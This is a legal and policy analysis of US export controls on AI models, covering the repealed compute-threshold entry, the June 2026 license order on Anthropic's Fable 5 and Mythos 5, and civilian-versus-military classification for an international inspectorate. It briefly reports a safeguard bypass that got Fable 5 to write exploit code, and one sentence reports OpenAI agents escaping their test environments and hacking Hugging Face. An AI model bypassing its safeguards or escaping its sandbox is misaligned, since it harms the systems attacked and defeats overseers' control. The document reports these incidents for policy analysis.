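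If a Brazilian company had used such chips in São Paulo to train a closed model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have needed an American license to send its own model to a customer in Argentina. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Later fine-tuning the weights on uncontrolled equipment would not have removed the license requirement.

BIS also warned cloud providers to ask certain customers whether they planned to export model weights. The warning applied when a provider helped train a 4E091 model for a customer whose parent company was outside the partner countries. A provider that did not ask might have aided a violation if the customer then sent the weights to the parent company's country without a license.

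### Why BIS counted operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, "a reasonable proxy" for the model's performance. It relied on research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more operations generally perform better. Developers also decide how much compute to use before they start training, so a company could know whether its model would be covered much earlier than if it had to test the finished model for dangerous skills.

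A test based on purpose, such as "specially designed", would have left many general-purpose models uncontrolled. BIS was worried that models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which they can do whether or not their developers intended it.

Controlling models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have achieved little, because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. Government experts expected the next generation, at about 10²⁶, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS therefore set the threshold at the frontier as of January 2025, without tying it to any tested ability. It said it would consider better measures as they became available.

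### Objections to the threshold

A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, and the rule's limits on chips show how fast BIS expected the frontier to advance. BIS let certain approved data-center operators install eight times as much computing power per country in 2027 as at the start of 2025. It set these limits to keep the operators about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. The weights threshold had no scheduled increases and would rise only if open models improved enough.

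If a developer's largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 and the developer tripled its compute each year, its largest model would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ in 2025 and 4.5 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Companies that keep their weights closed seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can only estimate how many models have passed 10²⁶. But the growth that BIS described would have brought more models under the entry each year, including some well behind the best.

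Better training methods cause the reverse problem. A later model trained with only 6 × 10²⁵ operations could perform as well as one that the entry covered, and its developer could export it freely.

The operations used in training after pretraining are harder to count than the formula suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. The entry does not make clear whether the discarded attempts count as training or as data preparation. The count is even harder for a developer who trains on answers from a rival's closed model, because the rule could require adding the operations used to train that model, a number the rival has probably never disclosed. The count also excludes the computation a model uses when it works on a task.

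One objection to the exemption for open weights is that a developer could not send a closed model to one bank in Warsaw but could publish it for everyone, including the Chinese military. BIS answered that open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that they let small companies build products and independent researchers study safety. It judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching. Because the rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, a Chinese company could loosen an American control by publishing a sufficiently good model.

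These objections are weaker when compute is used to pick out models for closer examination. Some errors in both directions are then tolerable, because officials look at each model before deciding anything. BIS, however, used the compute count to decide which exports needed a license, and then presumed denial for most of the world.

The threshold also did not separate military models from civilian ones. It would have covered a very large model trained only to forecast the weather. A small network that identifies tanks for a missile would have fallen far below 10²⁶ operations, though the munitions list covers it on other grounds. BIS cited, among other risks, that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help people make weapons, but such a model could be dangerous at a much smaller size.

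### From non-enforcement to repeal

Exporters never had to comply with the entry. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but compliance was not due until May 15. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Industry and some US partners had protested the rule.

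The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule on AI exports to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that BIS had still not formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

The announcement also left some doubt about older rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, clarified that companies headquartered in China still needed a license for advanced chips, even at sites in other countries, a requirement dating from 2023.

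The formal repeal came in an interim final rule published on November 19, 2026, at 91 FR 74970. It removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the other deletions that concern weights: the worldwide license requirement, the rule on models trained abroad, the warning to cloud companies and the definition of "model weights".

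A closed general-purpose model that no other entry describes is therefore EAR99, however many operations its training took. BIS can still restrict a particular company's models by letter.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

The new rule is mainly about chips and who uses them remotely. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the government said it aimed to prevent such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments.

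The rule does this with an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on who will use an item and for what. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to any country if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The main entry for advanced chips starts at 4,800 units per chip, so 2,500 chips at that level, or fewer faster ones, would reach the limit.

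Morrison Foerster points out several features that make the control hard to avoid:

- Data centers that are networked to work as a unit count together.
- A license may be necessary when a data center takes on such customers later, even if the original sale needed none.
- Building the chips into foreign equipment does not remove them from control through the de minimis rule.

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19.

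The rule also restored earlier license requirements for chips going to several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. In those five countries, shipments to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. BIS kept a few parts of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. It also tightened the checks on who designs the advanced chips that foreign factories make.

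Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without overturning it.

The United States has moved from controlling both the chips and the largest models to controlling only the chips, at least on its lists. Unless some other restriction applies, an American developer can now send closed weights of any size to a company headquartered in Singapore without a license, but it needs a license to send that company the advanced chips to run them.

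## The June 2026 license order on Anthropic's models

BIS can also require a license for an item without listing it. End-use controls, which depend on the user and the purpose, can cover anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. An American company can normally sell an office computer to a hospital in Shanghai without a license, but it needs one if it knows the computer is for an intelligence unit of the Chinese armed forces.

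These controls usually depend on what the exporter knows, but BIS can tell a company that certain transactions carry an unacceptable risk and need a license. It does so in an "is-informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice to a specific company. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or take comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions.

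BIS applied end-use controls to AI training in a policy statement on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The statement concerned models trained for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter of advanced chips may need a license if it knows that a cloud provider, in any country, will use the chips to train such a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who help with the training may also need a license.

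That guidance covered the inputs to foreign models, but in June 2026 Commerce used its military-intelligence rule to restrict access to two finished American models.

### From the order to its reversal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

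On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which was based on a copy Bloomberg had seen. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

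The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Only American citizens and lawful residents could still use the models freely. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying by disabling both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

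Lutnick lifted the requirement in two steps:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for every foreign person; Anthropic shuts the model down | The same |
| June 26 | No license for named partners, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | License still required |
| June 30 | License requirement lifted | License requirement lifted |
| July 1 | Available to a set of US organizations | Available worldwide |

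Lutnick wrote in the June 26 letter that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks". The model with fewer safeguards became available again first, probably because officials knew who would be using it.

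The June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick cited: Anthropic would proactively find and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane's lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order, so the firm is not a neutral source, but it quotes the reservation directly.

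Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised designated government partners access before release to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards. After the license requirement ended, the company was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could use Mythos 5.

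### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is an end-use control. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for any item the EAR covers if BIS finds too great a risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

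Each provision supports a part of the order that the other does not support well. The end-use control allows a private letter with immediate effect, but it concerns named countries. The statute is a better basis for a worldwide control, but it includes a process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process before treating the models as an emerging technology. The government could reply that Congress presumably meant interim controls for urgent cases.

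### Whether a model is "technology"

The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, while the EAR says "required". Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick never identified the items for which Claude was necessary. The firm also believes this is the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996.

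In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. Rozenshtein finds the weights the easiest to fit into the law. But customers never receive the weights of a hosted model, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

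A model's individual answer could also count as technology if it contained information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. For example, an explanation of how to build a hacking tool might fall under the existing entry for information about intrusion software. Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick named the models, not their answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help people make.

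The argument about answers is sound for some answers, but it would justify licensing or blocking those, not preventing a Canadian from using the model to summarize a contract. Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the EAR's exclusion for published software. That defense is weak because customers could use Fable 5 but could not obtain or pass on a copy of it.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

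Someone who asks Fable 5 to repair a program sees the repaired program but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS had long treated this kind of access as outside export controls. Companies relied on its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology.

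A Harvard Law Review article predicts Commerce will reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. But the EAR's deemed-export rule excludes object code, so sharing it is not a release, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The article argues that, by the same reasoning, letting someone use a hosted model should not count as a release just because they could distill it.

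The comparison works best for foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users overseas, the better argument is that Anthropic sends them only the model's answers. Distillation is also a poor reason to block every foreign user, since a laboratory needs far more answers to distill a model than an ordinary customer would request. Commerce could, however, reasonably treat it as a release when Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with the weights.

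Congress was already considering a bill to cover remote access. US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill that four senators introduced in December 2025. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed no further action as of June 2026.

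Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that the House thought Commerce lacked this power. Sen. McCormick's office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) partly supports this reading, since it notes that the 2018 statute does not explicitly address remote access. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about it.

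If the bill becomes law, it will settle the dispute over access but not the one over technology, because the model will still have to be an item under Commerce's jurisdiction. The bill covers foreign persons anywhere other than where the item is, even inside the United States, so it would cover a French engineer in San Francisco who used a model on a server in Oregon. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, although a letter to one company might not count as a regulation.

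BIS took a different approach to remote use of advanced chips in November 2026. It put the license requirement on those who supply the chips to data centers, so it did not have to argue that renting a chip is an export.

### Military intelligence as a reason for a worldwide rule

The military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a Norwegian hospital and a Russian intelligence officer. He did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk, but it considers it unprecedented to require a license on these grounds for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

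The government could defend the order's worldwide scope as a way to prevent diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer could easily evade a rule limited to users in China by opening an account from Singapore under a false name. But the same officer could also pretend to be American, and the order did not restrict Americans. To deal with disguised users, Commerce would have needed to check everyone's identity. The June 26 exemption fits the military-intelligence rule better because officials had considered the risk of diversion for particular recipients.

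### The case for acting and the case against

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defense of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

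Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS under secretary, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing office, was responsible for such assessments.

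Anthropic does not dispute that the underlying model is dangerous without safeguards. It describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so the government had good reason to take a bypass of its safeguards seriously, and it could not have issued an ordinary rule in time to address one.

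The facts of this bypass are less favorable to the government. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese company's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. If the results are right, a foreign intelligence service could have gotten the same help without Fable 5. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but the government has not published any evidence against the results. The tests covered only the reported technique, so they cannot rule out that another bypass would unlock more.

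Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached that view. If CAISI already held it about the old safeguards before June 12, the case for an emergency order was weak.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, criticized the order as unenforceable and unfair. It argued that users can hide their location and that an American could forward the model's answers to a foreigner. It also argued that the order singled out a company already in conflict with the administration. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models.

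In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objects that the government had no trusted process for checking Amazon's report and no intermediate remedies. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, does not assume that the order was retaliation. He proposes a statutory agency that could review an urgent claim within 72 hours, order temporary measures and publish findings within 30 days. For a narrow bypass, it might require only a patch and monitoring. The proposal meets the government's need for speed, but the agency would need far more staff than CAISI's roughly 30.

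### Congress and the courts

The four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18 and requested a response by June 26. Besides questions about process, they asked what technical evaluations Commerce had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to change before access could resume. The full list is in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

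It is unclear whether Commerce replied in writing, but Kessler addressed some of the same points in his testimony. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and argued that no review was required. License applications go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments, but is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process. That explains BIS's practice under the end-use control but does not answer the members' question about the separate process for emerging technologies.

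Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order canceled. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance.

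Legion also made an argument about the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many sanctions. The government has used that law to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the law protects the exchange of "informational materials", which Legion argued included Fable 5. Lutnick had relied on export control law instead, so the argument would have mattered most if the government had changed its legal basis.

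Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported on July 31. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether Commerce can use an is-informed letter to control access to a hosted model.

### A restriction without a classification

Commerce restricted two commercial models on military-intelligence grounds without any public finding that either was a munition. R Street Institute argues that a general-purpose model offered to hundreds of millions of users is not a defense article. Commerce did not have to settle that question, because the end-use control covers ordinary civilian items. Commerce also did not use ECCN 4E091, although the entry was still in the regulations.

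The choice of law also made the order easier to reverse. If the State Department had put the models on the munitions list, it would have had to notify Congress at least 30 days before removing them. Lutnick imposed and lifted the whole restriction in 18 days. On June 26 he could also treat the two versions of the same underlying model differently depending on who would receive them, which a list entry for the weights could not easily have done.

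The license order contained no general test that other developers could apply to their own models. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary cooperation on new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A developer may therefore find it hard to refuse a request like the one OpenAI received.

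Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use the temporary 0Y521 series to publish the technical limits that concern it. In November BIS instead repealed its only entry for model weights, so a developer cannot tell from the Commerce list whether its next model might prompt a similar letter.

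## Using classification to assign AI models to civilian or military bodies

A government can restrict a model without deciding whether it is military, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. But an international inspectorate with a purely civilian mandate would have no authority over a model until someone had decided it was civilian.

The United Nations already separates civilian from military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, and confined both to the "non-military domain". The June draft had applied this limit only to the resolution itself, but the July revision extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The final text does not define military purposes or name anyone to decide doubtful cases.

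This matters little while the panel only writes reports. In September 2026 the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If a defense ministry's agents had done the same, the panel would have had to decide whether it could discuss the incident.

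The military track is older and slower. Governments took up autonomous weapons in 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) attributes the halting progress since then largely to disputes over definitions. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) opened a broader discussion, which continued at informal meetings in Geneva in June 2026, according to Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026). In October the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced a forum on military AI and voluntary guidelines for industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). None of these forums has inspectors, so a model that leaves a civilian body's mandate would not come under a military body with similar powers.

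Several governments and companies now want a stronger body. On September 22, 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China did not sign. OpenAI has also proposed an international oversight organization, following a similar statement from Anthropic (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). A body that verifies compliance would need a rule for handling military models.

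### How existing texts draw the line

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A footnote defines civilian AI as all AI except systems "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. In the main text, however, whether AI counts as civilian depends on the "application context".

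These definitions can conflict. A commercial model that an army uses to choose targets is civilian under the footnote and military under the main text. The footnote's exclusion looked small in 2023, since the US government had invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while American companies had invested about $47 billion. But Trager and colleagues acknowledged that the private sector might not keep its lead, and the exclusion would grow if governments trained frontier models themselves.

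The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Article 2(3), in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers both modified and unmodified systems, whether a public or private organization uses them.

Recital 24, an explanatory passage that the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, works through the mixed cases:

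- A system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act.
- A civilian system that an army adopts falls outside the Act for that use.
- A military system that someone uses for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, comes under the Act, and the user must make sure that it complies.

The EU therefore classifies uses more than products, so the AI Act can cover a system in one use while exempting it in another. The military exclusion refers only to AI "systems", and the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter. A developer that sells a model in Europe therefore arguably keeps its duties for that model even when an army's system built on it is exempt.

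The European Commission's guidelines call for narrow readings of the AI Act's exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The hardest boundary to draw may lie outside the military, between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security. Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, points to the difficulty of separating the two. A tool for finding terrorists, for example, could serve either.

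The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defense because the organization's founding statute does. It also exempts national security activities, on the understanding that governments conduct them in line with international human rights law, according to a Commission proposal on EU Monitor. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the security exemption as a blanket one and notes that the convention's explanatory report extends it to any type of entity, which would include private companies. However, the Council of Europe (2024) states that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

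National laws often contain similar exclusions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defense rules out of its count because governments often don't publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. An international inspector would have the same problem if a government said its own military rules already covered a model.

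### One model under five sorting rules

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and sells it to businesses. A defense ministry buys a copy for office work. It also pays the company to fine-tune a second copy for planning military operations, which takes another 2 × 10²⁴ computing operations.

| Sorting rule | General-purpose model | Military fine-tune |
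|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Civilian | Military |
| Tested capability, such as skill at hacking | Military if it passes the threshold | Usually the same result, unless the fine-tuning changed that skill |
| Training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ | Above the threshold | Above it if the count includes the original training, far below it if not |
| Actual use | Civilian in an office, military if an officer uses it to pick targets | Military, but civilian if a relief agency borrows it to plan an evacuation |
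| Identity of the developer or customer | By developer, civilian; by customer, civilian for businesses but military for the ministry's office copy | By developer, civilian, since the same company trained it; by customer, military |

Design purpose gives the result most people would expect. Its weakness is the evidence, most of which belongs to the company and the ministry.

If a rule classified models as military based on their capabilities, a civilian inspectorate would lose authority over the most dangerous products on the public market. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would be among the first models to count as military because it broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. Capability is more useful for deciding how closely to examine a model. The September 2026 statement similarly calls for the new body to convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

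Training compute reveals nothing about military purpose, but it could still determine which models a developer must register.

A model's actual use is closest to what people worry about, but it can change from one prompt to the next. *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose chief executive asked that Claude not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The dispute involved the same general-purpose model in both civilian and military settings. A rule based on use would require an inspector to see how armed forces used the model, perhaps on classified networks that even the developer could not monitor.

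The identity of a model's developer or customer is the easiest fact to check, but governments can also easily change it. A state could move a project from a company to a ministry without changing the model's weights. A test based on the customer would also cover a copy that the military uses only for office work.

A workable rule would classify a version of a model as military only if its developer made it for military use and nobody used it for anything else. This is stricter than the EU rule, because an army could not remove a commercial model from civilian oversight just by adopting it.

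### What the nuclear and chemical treaties sort

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding AI controls with inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a large literature that draws on such precedents. Both treaties have tests that resemble "specially designed", but neither separates civilian items from military ones.

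Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country may supply states without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing certain nuclear materials only if the material comes under international safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, keeps a list of such equipment, which includes centrifuges built for civilian fuel plants. The phrase "especially designed or prepared" separates nuclear equipment from ordinary industrial goods, and classifying equipment this way leads to international inspections rather than preventing them.

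It can still be hard to tell what an item was designed for. In 2002 American agencies disagreed about whether Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminum tubes for centrifuges or for artillery rockets. After the invasion, American investigators searched the country and concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a broader test, called the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can also be made into mustard gas. A few drums held by a company that supplies printers would have a credible explanation, unlike hundreds of tons held by a company with no customers.

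The permitted purposes include some military ones, such as testing gas masks or using a toxic rocket fuel for propulsion. An army's involvement therefore does not determine whether the treaty bans an activity.

The second half of the chemical test would help with AI because it checks a claimed purpose against observable facts. If a ministry described a model as an artillery planner, a reviewer could check whether its training data, number of users and connections to other systems fitted that description. A model that the ministry had trained on general web text and offered to 200,000 staff would not fit. But quantity is a weaker guide for model weights than for chemicals, since one copy can serve many purposes.

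An AI body could also copy the nuclear approach by listing what is specific to frontier AI, whoever owns it. Trager and colleagues mention an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would cover both civilian and military uses. Such a body would not have to sort AI into civilian and military, but they expect it to take prolonged effort because arms control is slow and often fails.

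### When the military label brings exemption

American companies usually try to keep their products off the munitions list, as Boeing did with a sensor used in its airliners. An inspectorate that covered only civilian models would reverse this incentive, because a military label would exempt a model from inspection.

The difference can be written as a simple condition. Let I be the cost of the civilian oversight that the label avoids, including any secrets that inspectors might learn. Let R be the cost of the restrictions that the label brings. A government or company gains from the military label when:

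I > R

In American export control, I is small for most commercial products and R is large, because the State Department's rules are stricter than Commerce's. Under a civilian inspectorate, I could be large for a frontier model, and R could be zero if no military body imposed duties of its own.

Civil aviation shows how a treaty can keep R above zero. Trager and colleagues modeled their organization partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, covers only civil aircraft. Aircraft used in military, customs and police services count as state aircraft. They are exempt from the convention's rules for civil aircraft, but they need special permission to fly over another country, so an airline would gain little from calling its jets military. Governments must also have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write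 rules for their state aircraft.

The nuclear safeguards system has a looser exclusion. The United States offered to open its civilian nuclear facilities to international inspectors, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require, but it excluded activities with direct national security significance. It decides for itself which activities those are and faces almost no consequences for excluding them, though other countries accept this because they already know that the United States has nuclear weapons.

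An AI treaty could discourage use of the exemption by requiring any government that claimed it to control the model as a munition. The government would have to license each export of the weights and keep civilian customers off that version. A company with millions of users would have good reason to oppose the label. The requirement would be much less of a deterrent to a ministry that had trained a model for its own use and never planned to sell it. Governments also run their own licensing systems and could approve exports to their allies without much scrutiny.

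### Who should prove what

The "specially designed" test puts the burden of proof on the exporter, who needs development records to claim a release based on purpose. An AI treaty could apply the same principle by requiring whoever wants to move a model out of civilian oversight to prove that it qualifies. That party would usually be a government, and if the records were missing or secret, the model would stay with the civilian body.

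An American exporter looks for evidence of civilian purpose, such as a marketing plan that mentions airliners, but a government seeking an exemption would look for evidence of military purpose. It could create that evidence as easily as companies can, since a single sentence in a contract could describe an ordinary model as a planning tool for the army.

The word "exclusively" in the EU rule offers some protection, because one civilian customer would disprove the claim. But a government cannot show directly that nobody anywhere uses a model for civilian work. A fair rule would divide the burden. The government would first show that:

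1. The version has its own weights, which differ from those of any product on sale.
2. Its training data or its connections to military systems fit the stated purpose.
3. Only named military organizations have access to it.

The civilian body could then rebut the claim with evidence of a single civilian use or sale, and would not have to prove that the government had acted in bad faith.

If the civilian body wrongly keeps a military model, inspectors may learn something about a weapon, but if it wrongly releases a general-purpose model to the military body, people outside the country may never examine that model again. Governments will care more about the first mistake because it harms them directly, while the public in other countries bears much of the risk from the second. A civilian default is therefore reasonable, even though it will sometimes inconvenience a ministry that honestly claims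 a model is military.

### A referral procedure modeled on commodity jurisdiction

An international procedure could borrow the basic form of a commodity jurisdiction request and repair some of its weaknesses:

1. **Default.** Every model above a compute threshold starts under the civilian body, whoever trained it.
2. **Filing.** Only a government may ask to remove a model. It files for one version, names the model it came from and supplies a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
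3. **Panel.** Five technical and legal experts hear the case. The government and the civilian body may each strike names from the list of candidates, as parties to an arbitration often do.
4. **Deadline.** The panel rules within 45 days. If it fails to do so, the model stays under the civilian body. The ministry may use the model in the meantime.
5. **Appeal.** A separate group of experts reviews a disputed ruling within 30 days.
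6. **Review.** The exemption lapses if anyone releases the version for civilian use, trains it further beyond a set amount or connects it to a new type of system.

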